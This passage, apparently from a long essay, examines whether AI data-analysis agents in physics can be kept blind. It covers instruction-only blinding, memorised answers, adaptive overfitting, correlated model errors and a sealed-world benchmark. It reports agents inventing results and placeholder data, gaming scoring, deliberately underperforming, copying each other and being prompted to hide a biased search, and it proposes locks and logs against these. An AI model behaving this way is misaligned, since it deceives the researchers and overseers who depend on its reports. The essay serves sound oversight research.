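This evidence is experimental, but most of it concerns convenience. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the difference. Every team used one safeguard or the other, so the experiment did not measure how much time blinding adds to an ordinary open analysis. The method itself partly explains the result about changes of plan, because a team that has worked with nearly real data has already met many of the surprises that force a preregistered team to change its plan. That is still a practical advantage, and 59 teams used blinded data without needing more time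 than the preregistered teams. The experiment could not test whether the blinded teams were less biased or closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true relation between religion and well-being.

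## Can an AI analyst be kept blind?

Physicists have begun to hand whole data analyses to AI analysts, which are language-model agents that plan, code, run and report the work. An agent may still need blinding even though it has no career to advance. Language models are trained on text that includes published results, and an agent can change its method after seeing an unexpected answer, as a physicist can.

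### Just Furnish Context

The most developed attempt to make AI analysts work blind is a system called Just Furnish Context. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues used it to make five measurements from old data taken by ALEPH, a detector at LEP, and one from public CMS data. A physicist writes a short prompt that names the measurement and the location of the data. An orchestrator agent then assigns the work to other agents, and reviewing agents must approve each stage before the next begins. An analysis takes about ten hours.

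The blinding follows the practice of large collaborations. The agents first write a strategy that defines the signal region, then develop their cuts and background estimates. To calculate the expected result, they replace the real data in the signal region with simulated data that match the prediction exactly, with no random fluctuations. They also run injection tests with artificial signals.

Next, the agents run the analysis on a random 10% of the real data in the signal region. They write a draft report and fill in a seven-item checklist, which includes whether the background estimate passed its tests and whether the 10% sample showed anything strange. The system then pauses for a human, who can approve the unblinding, request changes or end the analysis. The agents should analyze all the data only after the human approves.

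### What stops the agents from looking early?

The agents have a standing instruction to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved." Moreno and colleagues describe no technical barrier enforcing it. The agents have the data's location, and one of their early tasks is to explore the data. The system runs 35 automatic checks on plots and numbers, such as whether axis labels have units, but the paper lists none that would detect a program reading the signal region. The halt before unblinding also seems to depend on an agent following instructions, because the orchestrator that has to stop is itself a language-model agent.

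An agent could break the rule without meaning to. Moreno and colleagues found that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. For example, an agent may keep using fixed font sizes in its plots after being told not to. That mistake is visible in the finished plot, but nobody can tell from the plot whether the agent looked at the signal region while choosing the cuts.

In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeat a published simulation study of Higgs bosons at a proposed collider. They told it to work out the method from a local copy of the original paper but not to use the published numbers as targets. Nothing prevented it from reading the results. They acknowledge this limitation, calling their study "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded".

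The agent's results matched the four published values to within about 2%. Gao and colleagues fixed the analysis before they formally compared the results and did not adjust it afterwards, but the published numbers could have influenced the agent while it was building the analysis.

### A Higgs result that moved towards 1

In the CMS measurement, the agents looked for Higgs bosons that decay into two tau particles, which are heavy relatives of the electron. They measured the signal strength, the rate of these decays divided by the rate the Standard Model predicts. A value of 1 would match the prediction, and 0 would mean no such decays. CMS physicists had already published a value of 1.01 ± 0.41 for the same type of event.

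The agents' first unblinded fit gave 0.34 ± 1.20. Moreno and colleagues trace the low value to the background from top quarks. The agents had taken the size of this background from simulation and given it an arbitrary uncertainty of 35%. They had also measured it in real data but had not used that measurement in the fit. When they included the measurement, the result became 1.20 ± 1.13.

There was a good physical reason for the change. Top quarks almost always decay into bottom quarks, which produce jets that the detector can often recognise. The agents had excluded events with such jets from the signal region, so they could use those events as a separate sample rich in top quarks. That sample showed about 35% less top-quark background than the simulation predicted, with an uncertainty of 12%. With less background to subtract, the fit attributed more signal-region events to the Higgs boson.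 A direct measurement is better than an arbitrary assumption whichever way it moves the result, and the agents could have justified using it before they saw any result.

But the agents made the change after seeing the result, and it moved the result closer to the expected value. Blinding is meant to prevent this kind of change. The first result was only about half a standard error below 1, so its value was no evidence of a mistake. If the first fit had given 1.20, the agents might have kept the arbitrary assumption, along with any other weakness that raised the result.

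The arbitrary assumption should not have lasted that long, but the AI reviewers who examined the expected result had let it through. The agents' own test of the model's fit to the data was also faulty for a time and rated every fit as nearly perfect. After they replaced it with a standard test, the main fit passed only narrowly, with a probability of 6.5%.

Under the lenient rule for corrections after unblinding, a team must report every change. Moreno and colleagues report this one, but the agents' short paper on the measurement gives only the final value and emphasises how close it is to the CMS result. With errors this large, any value between about −0.2 and 2.2 would have agreed with CMS to within one sigma.

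The case also shows a problem with the 10% sample. Moreno and colleagues write that the human can raise concerns at the halt without biasing the result, but by then the human has seen the answer from the sample. In many measurements that answer would be too imprecise to matter much, but here the statistical error in the full data was only 0.23, while the systematic error was 1.10. With a tenth of the data, the statistical error would be about 0.73. If the systematic error stayed the same, the total error would rise only from about 1.1 to about 1.3, so the sample would give the answer almost as precisely as the full data.

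### A model may remember the answer

A physicist may know a few earlier measurements of a quantity, but a language model may have been trained on most of the literature about it. Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *HEP-Ex-Bench* that an agent that reproduces a published value may simply have recalled it or looked it up.

The agent in Just Furnish Context did not always need to recall the expected result, because some prompts supplied it or named a paper that contained it. The Higgs prompt named two CMS papers, one of which contains the value 1.01. The prompt for an earlier test, which measured the number of neutrino types, included the published answer, 2.9840 ± 0.0082. Another prompt told the agent that part of its data should match a theoretical prediction exactly.

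The agents did not just copy known answers, however. They measured the width of the Z boson, which is related to its lifetime, as 2.451 ± 0.012 GeV. ALEPH's published value is 2.495 ± 0.004 GeV, so their result was 3.4 sigma too low for one of the best-known quantities in particle physics. They reported it anyway and traced the problem to an imperfect correction for events lost in the selection. When Moreno and colleagues repeated the Higgs analysis once with another model, Claude Fable 5, the best fit was slightly below zero, also unlike the published value.

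Recall could still influence the smaller choices within an analysis. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, tested this in biology. He gave Claude a table of measurements for 100 genes and asked it to choose and rank the 20 best targets for cancer drugs, using only the table. He then repeated the request with codes in place of the gene names.

In colorectal cancer, Claude ranked the gene KRAS first when gene names were visible and fifth when they were hidden. When the names were visible, its justification cited existing drugs that act on KRAS, although the table it was given did not include them. Across four cancers, hiding the names changed an average of 16% of the top 20 genes. Part of this change may be random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but well-known genes tended to rank higher when their names were visible.

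Hiding the names changed only 10% of the list for the cancer whose data pointed most clearly to certain genes, and 25% for the cancer whose data were most ambiguous. If the same holds in physics, recall will influence an agent most when it has to choose between several defensible cuts, which is also when a physicist's expectations can do the most harm.

Codes do not always hide what the data describe. Cuccarese notes that a gene mutated in 42% of colorectal cancers is almost certainly KRAS, whatever its label. Physicists would face a similar problem if they tried to disguise the Higgs boson's mass by multiplying every energy in the data by a secret factor. The agent could calculate the factor from the Z boson's peak in the same data, which it knows should be at 91.2 GeV.

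Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, had nine language models predict the properties of molecules, with the information disguised at six levels. At some levels they hid only the name of the property. A model might still recognise the molecules and recall their values, so at the highest level they also reversed and rescaled the values and replaced the characters that describe each molecule's structure.

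The models showed no sign of having memorised the exact values in three older data sets. But even without seeing any examples, the largest models predicted solubility values that had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9 with the measured ones. They had learned enough chemistry to estimate the results roughly, which is enough to cause experimenter's bias.

A hidden offset such as KTeV's would give better protection in a precision measurement. An agent might remember the published value, but it could not tell whether a displayed value of −67 corresponded to an actual result above or below it. This works only if the agent cannot find the offset or repeat the fit without it.

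### Thousands of looks at the same data

The student in Oser's simulation tuned ten cuts, but an AI agent could try thousands of versions of an analysis in a night, using each result to choose the next. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, because each question depends on earlier answers from the same data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the mathematical study of how far such answers can be from the truth.

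Their theory covers questions whose answer is an average, such as what fraction of events pass a certain cut. Suppose an analyst asks k such questions, or takes k looks, at a sample of n events. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the chance that any one answer is wrong by more than α is at most 2e^(−2nα²). The chance that at least one of the k answers is that wrong is at most k times as large. To keep that chance small, α has to be roughly

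√(log k / n).

The logarithm grows so slowly that even a million looks do little harm. But if the analyst can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, the error can grow as

√(k / n).

Suppose, for example, that someone labels each of 10,000 events A or B by tossing a coin, so no rule can really predict the labels. An agent tries 101 random rules. By chance, each rule is right about 50% of the time, give or take 0.5 percentage points. The agent reverses every rule that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 50.4%. It then lets all 101 rules vote on each event.

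On the same 10,000 events, the majority vote is right about 53.2% of the time, which is 6.4 sigma better than guessing and well beyond the threshold for a discovery in physics. On new events it would be right only half the time. If the agent had instead picked the best of the 101 original rules, its score would typically have been about 2.5 sigma too high. The vote inflates the score much more because it combines the small advantage each rule had by chance on these events.

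Dwork and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to each answer reduces the problem. They borrowed the idea from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any individual. The noise hides the effect of any single event, so the analyst can learn about the general pattern but not much about the accidents of one sample. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, improved the guarantee. With noise, the error grows roughly as

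k^(1/4) / √n.

The table applies the three formulas to a sample of one million events. The formulas leave out constants and some slowly growing factors, so the table shows how quickly the error grows rather than its exact size.

| Looks | All fixed in advance | Adaptive, with noise | Adaptive, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |

Blinding limits the number of looks at the real data. An agent can test thousands of cuts on simulated events without learning anything about the random fluctuations in the real ones. If it then opens the signal region once, it has taken one look. Every change after unblinding adds another look. In Just Furnish Context, every change the human requests at the halt also adds one, because the agents then analyze the 10% sample again.

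People overfit in this way too. Dwork and colleagues cite competitions run by the company Kaggle, where participants submit prediction programs, see their scores on a fixed set of test data, and can use each score to improve their next program. At the end, Kaggle scores the best programs on data it has not used before, and the results are often noticeably worse.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) warns of the same danger with language models, which produce false positives if they search the same results repeatedly and then choose which analysis to report. The paper compares this with reporting a model's first analysis, chosen before it has seen any results.

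The formula for adaptive looks without noise describes the worst case, in which the analyst exploits every chance fluctuation, as in the majority vote. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that in practice, people who reuse test data often overfit less than that. An agent told to make a signal as significant as possible may come closer to the worst case than most people do. The paper proposes telling the agent only whether a change has been accepted, not its score, so that it learns less from each look.

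This theory deals with chance fluctuations, but in the Higgs measurement the systematic error was almost five times the statistical error. Neither noise nor fresh data would have solved that problem. The agents' choice of background estimate would have shifted the result in a new sample too.

### Instructions and locks

Blinding also works only if the analysts are willing to stay blind. Klein and Roodman never claimed that it could stop deliberate bias, and collaborations have relied on their members' honesty. There are reasons not to trust AI agents in the same way. Researchers have caught agents exploiting flaws in how their work is scored, and some models have deliberately underperformed on tests.

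Such cases do not show how often an agent would open a hidden signal region. But a team that relies only on an instruction not to open it is assuming that the agent never will, and has no way to check.

The alternative is to keep the signal region on a computer that the agent cannot reach and give the agent only simulated events, sidebands and other control samples. When the agent has finished, a separate program runs its code on the hidden data. Novák and colleagues do something similar when they test agents on sealed worlds, and they also check the records of each session for attempts to reach the hidden answers. Fermilab's muon experiment used this approach with human analysts. Outsiders set the detector clock to a secret frequency, so the analysts could not recover the true value from their data.

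Restricting access to data may be easier with an AI agent than with a physicist. Members of a collaboration need its data for calibration and other measurements, but an agent can work in an isolated computing environment that contains only the files for its task.

A team can also give the agent less to do. Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, divided a search for Higgs bosons into five fixed steps and had agents write the code for each. The aim was to maximise the expected significance, and the team did not report the observed significance. An agent with narrow tasks has less opportunity to influence the result, but it also cannot plan an analysis, and planning is much of what makes Just Furnish Context useful.

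An agent, like a person, cannot notice an unexpected problem in data withheld from it. Public data are also hard to withhold, because an agent with internet access could go to CERN's website and download the CMS events its team had locked away, or look up the published result. Without internet access, it could not search for the papers it needs to choose standard methods. The team could give it a selection of papers with the results removed, but could not remove what the model had learned in training.

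### Fresh memory and complete logs

Some parts of blinding are easier with AI agents than with people. Nobody can make a physicist forget a result, but Just Furnish Context starts each agent as a new process with no memory of earlier work and gives it only the documents it needs. One reviewing agent does not see the system's rules or the earlier reviews, so that it can judge the physics as an outside referee would.

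Fresh agents could also help with corrections after unblinding. In the Higgs case, a team could have shown a fresh agent both estimates of the top-quark background and the evidence for each, but not the result of the fit. The agent could have chosen between the estimates without knowing that the first result was 0.34. Moreno and colleagues do not report trying this.

The team would have to be careful about what it passed on. The agents in Just Furnish Context share a log of decisions and failed attempts, and an agent that read about the low result there would no longer be blind. Even without the log, an agent would know from its training that physicists expect a value near 1.

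A team might be able to measure stopping bias directly by running many copies of the same agent. It could show half of them a first result of 0.34 and the other half 1.20, then count how often each group went back to replace the background estimate. If the agents shown 0.34 did so more often, the difference would measure the bias. Physicists can't repeat an analysis this way because they would remember the previous attempt.

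Agents can also leave a much fuller record than people do. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues saved all of the language model's inputs and outputs, along with the results of running its code. In their main test, the model failed at 175 of 657 attempted steps, and the logs showed that it had made up placeholder data in 23 of those failures. With a similar record, a collaboration could check whether an agent had opened the signal region, how many times it had looked at real data, and what it knew when it changed its method.

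Such records matter because rerunning an agent doesn't reliably show what it did the first time. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues set the model's main control for randomness to zero, but its output still varied between identical runs.

A log is less useful if the agent decides what goes into it. In Just Furnish Context, agents can add to the shared log but are not supposed to alter earlier entries. This rule does not help if an agent never records that it looked at the data. An automatic record of every file the agent opens would be harder to evade, provided the agent cannot switch it off. Gao and colleagues also stored checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, its checksum no longer matches, so a reader can verify that a team used the analysis it had fixed before it saw the answer.

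## Do several AI analysts count as independent teams?

A collaboration can start a hundred AI analysts in an afternoon and keep each in its own container, with no memory of the others. Their errors may still be related, because the analysts may all be copies of one language model, or of a few models that were trained on much the same text. If their errors were unrelated, they would be a far stronger check than the four teams that made the first image of a black hole.

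### Five attitudes towards one hypothesis

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran an AI version of a many-analyst study on three data sets. One was the red-card data that 29 human teams had analysed. Another came from an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down. The third came from long-running surveys of American voters, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

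The question in the original red-card study was vague, so Bertran and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. The agents decided everything else, including which data to exclude, what to adjust for and how to calculate the uncertainty.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Of the five prompt versions, one was neutral, one sceptical and one hopeful, and two told the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis. The more extreme of these two also told the agent not to disclose the search in its report.

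An AI auditor read the full record of each run because, in early trials, some agents that could not open the data files still wrote confident reports with invented results. Others repeated the published red-card findings from memory. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the audit. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) gives a pass rate of 86% and cites the version published in July 2026, so the audit or the set of runs may have changed between versions.

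Even the runs that passed reached opposite conclusions from the same data. In the voter surveys, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most extreme prompt than with the sceptical one in the voter data, and 66 points higher in the programming data.

The agents reached their results through ordinary analysis choices. In the red-card data, sceptical agents often accounted for the same player appearing many times, which usually widens the error bars, while agents looking for support used less cautious methods. In the programming data, agents looking for support were more likely to remove outliers. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with the two confirmation-seeking prompts, compared with just over a fifth of the others, but it could not reject a choice merely because it was convenient.

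Few scientists would use such a prompt, so these figures measure how far someone can push an agent rather than how biased agents normally are. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones might refuse the extreme prompt or follow it more skilfully.

The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models whose runs it evaluated. Sonnet 4.5's runs failed the audit least often, at 18%, compared with 48% for the worst of the Qwen models. Its analyses may have been the best of the four, but they may also have passed more often because the auditor tended to make the same choices. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the verdicts and found no major disagreements.

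### 150 agents and one fund

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) followed the design of the finance study with 164 human teams. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Of these agents, 100 ran on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed and reported a trend in percent per year.

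The agents disagreed most about trading volume, where the middle half of their estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points. The choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variance. Agents that used dollars typically found that volume had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that used shares found that it had fallen by 4.6%. Both results can be right because the fund's price rose. Among agents that had made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates differed by no more than 0.25 points, so the 150 agents had in effect given two answers. For the other five hypotheses, the most important choice explained between 14% and 88% of the variance.

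Gao and Xiao then gave each agent written reviews by other AI agents. In response, 42% of the agents changed what they measured, but the spread of the estimates hardly changed. Overall, agents were slightly more likely to move away from the middle of the group than towards it.

In the last stage, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread then fell by 80 to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation, and the volume results support them: 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, the agents should have moved mainly toward it.

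Nobody could tell how much the human finance teams had copied one another. A collaboration has good reason to suspect copying among AI agents, so it should record each agent's results before showing that agent anyone else's.

### Choices that nobody listed

Researchers usually compare analyses by sorting the analysts' decisions into a fixed list of categories. Bertran and colleagues used 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted from one group of red-card runs fit none of them.

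The ForkSCOPE system instead builds the list from the analysts' code and reports. Balaji and colleagues applied it to 204 of the AI analyses of the red-card data and 19 of the human ones. It found 317 decision points. Most came up in only a few analyses, but 17 came up in at least a quarter and divided the analysts. The original researchers' list lacked 60% of the most common decision points. The choice most closely associated with an agent's verdict was how it calculated its standard errors.

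Some decisions appeared in an agent's code but not in its report. Balaji and colleagues estimated the share at 7 to 9%, but it roughly doubled when a different model compared the code with the report. The total of 317 is also uncertain, because repeated runs on identical input gave between about 281 and 317. The common decision points were more stable, and when the researchers rebuilt the whole list from scratch, they recovered all 40 that had come up in more than ten analyses.

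A list built this way can only contain choices that at least one analyst made. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data. In the human study, 58% of the teams calculated relative changes instead, which no agent did. The instructions may partly explain this, since they asked for an average change per year. Studying the agents' disagreements could not have revealed the missing method.

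### Why spread is not independence

Two runs of one model can disagree because the model picks its words partly at random, which changes some choices but not others. Disagreement among agents therefore doesn't by itself show that they are independent.

Suppose the model always makes a mistake that raises every agent's estimate by 5 units, and other choices move each estimate up or down by about 3 units. Researchers who run 150 agents will see a spread of about 3 units. If they treat the runs as independent, they will calculate the average's standard error as 3/√150, or about 0.24 units. The average is actually about 5 units too high, roughly twenty times that figure, and the researchers can't detect this from the spread because the mistake shifts every estimate equally.

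Agents can also agree because they share a habit. Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models. All but one measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A team using only Codex would have seen almost complete agreement that volume was falling, and might never have noticed that the answer depended on the unit.

### How closely do models' errors match?

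Researchers need questions with known answers to measure shared errors directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random guessing. Models from the same company matched more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

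Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for the effective number of teams, nine models with that correlation count as

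9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is better than any single model. But all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would all have been wrong on fewer than one item on average.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, programmers fail together only because some inputs are hard, but Kohli's nine models made many of the same mistakes even on items that people found no harder than others. Their majority vote was 72% accurate, while independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. How hard people found an item explained only about 7 to 14% of that gap.

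The numbers differ for other panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured ten models on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. It also reports that a panel of 16 models counted as only about 4.7 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

| Study | Models | Task | Average correlation | Effective number |
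|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.391 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | Which of two answers is better? | 0.206 | 3.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | Will an event happen? | 0.771 | 1.2 |

The forecasting figure needs careful interpretation because when an unlikely event happens, sensible forecasters are all wrong in the same direction. This affects human forecasters too, and their usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. The effective number also depends on which models are on the panel. Kohli's nine models had an effective number of 2.0 on RewardBench, compared with 3.5 for the other panel.

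None of these tasks resembles a physics analysis, which involves hundreds of decisions and hours of work. The closest evidence comes from programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using different models and programming languages. As with the students' programs, many failed on the same inputs, often where the requirements were hard or ambiguous.

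Even so, using several programs helped. A single program failed on average in 387 of a million tests, while a majority vote of three failed in 131. If the failures had been independent, a majority vote of three would have failed less than once in a million tests, so assuming independence would have understated the failure rate by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Compared with human teams

The human finance study took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents cost $1,558 and finished all three stages in about 25 hours. At that price, a collaboration could run a many-analyst study on every important result, which would be too much to ask of human teams.

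Agents are also easier to separate than human teams. The Event Horizon Telescope relied on its teams to keep their images to themselves, whereas a container can stop an agent from reaching another's files. This separation has to be set up, however. In trial runs without containers, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied one another's work. Even with containers, agents may still make similar choices because of what they have in common from training.

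Human teams are probably more diverse than AI analysts, although they also share textbooks and expectations. Kohli's effective number for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But the annotators were ordinary people judging sentences, and physicists who trained in the same few groups may be more alike.

The low cost of agents makes selective reporting much easier. In a human many-analyst study, dozens of teams know what they found and would notice if the organisers published only one result. A single researcher can run 30 agents in private and publish only the most convenient report. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of supporting a claim, the chance that at least one of 30 does so is 96%. The published analysis might pass any review, because its only flaw would be the omission of the other 29.

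As with a drug trial, the researcher can register the plan first, including the number of agents, the models and the prompts, and then publish every result. The exact prompts matter because an agent's report may omit them, as happened with the most extreme prompt in Bertran and colleagues' experiment.

### Making the teams more independent

Using models from different developers is the obvious first step. Doing so changed the answers in Gao and Xiao's volume test. Even the two Claude models tended to use different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one statistic and every Opus agent used another.

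The benefit of using models from different families may be smaller than it looks. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method of reading them, the error correlation was 0.26 for mixed-family pairs and 0.36 for same-family pairs. But both models in mixed-family pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another method, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

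The arithmetic explains why. If each of two models accepts a fraction p of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, both accept the same false claim with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

When each analyst's error rate p is 20%, lowering the correlation r between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving r at 0.36 and lowering p to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A collaboration that replaces an accurate model with a weaker one from another company could therefore have more shared mistakes.

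Varying the prompts also helps, although it does not give a model knowledge it lacks. If sceptical and hopeful agents reach the same result, the result does not depend much on attitude. Several people could also write the instructions separately, so that one person's wording does not push every agent towards the same method.

A more direct approach is to assign the methods instead of waiting for agents to produce them. The Event Horizon Telescope did something like this when two of its teams mainly used CLEAN and two mainly used other methods. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists every reasonable choice in a published study and another rejects the indefensible ones and sets the statistical test. A third agent calculates the results only after these steps, and a fourth checks the third's code, so no agent checks its own work.

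*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied this approach to 324 papers using newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The agents ran 62,409 analyses. For papers that had reported an effect in a particular direction, an average of 25% of the analyses gave an effect in that direction with a p-value below 0.10. The agents may have caused some of the failures, because they often had to rebuild the data and could reproduce only 42% of the original estimates. The system also has a form of blinding built in, because it restricts what the agents can see so that they cannot choose analyses by their results.

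Even this system depends on which model writes the list. In their earlier study, Gao and Xiao had a model from another developer repeat the work on ten papers, and it reached the same overall verdict on six. For one of the other four, its list left out an adjustment for a trend that predated the event under study. The paper's conclusion then held in 46% of the analyses, compared with 10% with the first model's list, which included the adjustment. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models.

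Giving AI agents different software can expose bugs in a library they would otherwise share. In a physics experiment, giving them different forms of the data matters more, because agents that all start from the same calibrated file will have its faults in their results. A collaboration could have one group of agents start from the raw detector signals and another from the standard files, much as Fermilab's muon teams used four ways of reconstructing particles. It could also keep at least one human team, whose mistakes are less likely to come from a model's training.

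The auditors need the same treatment as the analysts. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades others, it overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. An auditor from a different developer would reduce this problem, but two accurate models can still share a mistake. A collaboration would have to test the models on data whose correct answer it has withheld from them to find out how often this happens in a real analysis.

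## Can an AI analysis be tested on data whose answer is hidden?

A collaboration cannot use real data to find out whether its AI analysts share a mistake, because nobody knows the true answer. With simulated data, it can choose the answer and hide it from the analysts. Physicists do this on a small scale with injection tests, and the Event Horizon Telescope did it with synthetic sources. HEP-Ex-Bench, a benchmark published in November 2026, does it for complete analyses by AI agents. Its builders, Novák and colleagues, include all five physicists behind Just Furnish Context, the system that Moreno and colleagues used for their measurements.

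### One public world and many sealed ones

The agent receives a task, a simulated data set called the public world, and ordinary simulated events made with the detector's default settings. It has up to 7.5 hours to write a program that does the whole analysis, and it may search the web for published methods. The evaluators then freeze the program and run it offline on sealed worlds, simulated data sets whose true values are hidden. The agent takes no further part, so it cannot adjust the analysis after seeing a result.

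Novák and colleagues built the worlds from CMS's full detector simulation, which follows every particle through the detector. They gave the sealed worlds different true values, such as different Higgs boson masses, and some worlds contain no Higgs bosons. Each world also has one of 13 detector profiles, most of which shift and blur the measured momenta or change how often the detector recognises a particle. The number of background events varies randomly by more than the size of the signal, so an agent's program could not work out the signal from the file size.

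| Task | What the program must find | Sealed worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs mass | The mass and signal strength, from decays into four electrons or muons | 40 |
| Higgs width | The width and signal strength, from the same decays | 30 |
| Lepton calibration | Corrections to the measured momenta and detection rates of electrons and muons | 10 |
| Jet calibration | Corrections to the energy scale and resolution of jets | 10 in the main text, 32 in the appendix |

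Each task also has an expert reference analysis that follows a published CMS method. It runs under the same rules as the agents' programs, without access to the hidden values. Each agent's score is a percentage of the reference's score on the same worlds.

### Right for the wrong reason

An AI agent can report the Higgs boson's mass as 125 GeV from memory, without analysing any data. That answer would look excellent on real data, but it would be wrong by 10 GeV on simulated data generated with a hidden mass of 115 GeV.

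An agent can also tune its program too closely to the public world. Suppose the program assumes the detector's default settings, but in one sealed world the detector reads every momentum 0.5% too high. The mass calculated from those momenta is then also 0.5% too high, or about 0.6 GeV. *Higgs boson mass measurement using H→ZZ→4ℓ decays at CMS* (Rosenzweig, 2019) reports a mass of 125.26 ± 0.21 GeV from these decays in the 2016 CMS data, so an error of 0.6 GeV would be about three times the uncertainty. A good program avoids this error by measuring the Z boson's mass in each world, comparing it with the known value, and correcting the momenta.

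Lucky guesses are harder to recognise, because in one world a guess can by chance be closer to the truth than a sound analysis. In a simple simulation, Novák and colleagues tested seven kinds of bad analysis, including one that always reports 125 GeV and one that states uncertainties three times too small. On a single world, a bad analysis beat the expert reference up to 35% of the time. If that world had a mass of 125 GeV, the analysis that always reported 125 GeV scored higher than the reference, which had measured the mass. Bad analyses beat the reference at most about 3% of the time with ten worlds, and less than 0.5% of the time with twenty.

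### What a wrong answer costs

For each world, the program gives a value and an uncertainty σ. Write z for the error, meaning the reported value minus the true one, divided by σ. The penalty is

ln(σ / σ_ref) + (z² − 1) / 2,

where σ_ref is the uncertainty of the expert reference in the same world. The logarithm rewards precision, and the other term punishes errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty. If the program is exactly as precise as the reference, the logarithm is zero. An error of one σ then costs nothing, an error of two σ costs 1.5, and an error of three σ costs 4.

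The agent that reports 125 GeV in the world where the mass is 115 is off by 10 GeV. If it and the reference both state an uncertainty of 0.21 GeV, z is 10/0.21, or about 48, and the penalty is about 1,133. The penalty has no upper limit, so one answer like this ruins the mass score even if the other 39 are perfect. The agent could reduce the penalty by stating a larger uncertainty. With 125 ± 10 GeV, z is 1 and the penalty falls to ln(10/0.21), or about 3.9. That is the lowest possible penalty for reporting 125 in this world, and it is about the same as for a three-σ error.

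A program that crashes or returns no mass receives a penalty of about 4.5, the same as if it had reported the middle of the allowed range with an uncertainty that covers the range. An agent therefore cannot improve its score by refusing to answer in difficult worlds.

This kind of formula is called a proper scoring rule, because an analyst gets the best average score by stating an honest uncertainty. Suppose an analyst's errors are typically 0.2 GeV. Claiming 0.1 GeV adds 0.69 to the score for precision but subtracts 1.5 for the larger values of z, a net loss of 0.81. Claiming 0.4 GeV subtracts 0.69 and adds only 0.37 for the smaller values of z, a net loss of 0.32, so the rule penalizes overconfidence more than excess caution.

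Novák and colleagues average the penalties over the worlds and turn the result into a score,

score = e^(−2 × penalty).

If the uncertainties are correctly estimated, the score equals (σ_ref / σ)². Since uncertainties shrink with the square root of the amount of data, a score of 50% means the analysis is as precise as the reference would be with half the data.

The total penalty also includes smaller terms for faults a reviewer would look for. For example, a program loses points if its model fits the data poorly, or if the numbers in its report differ from those the evaluators get when they refit the model.

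### A small bias in every world

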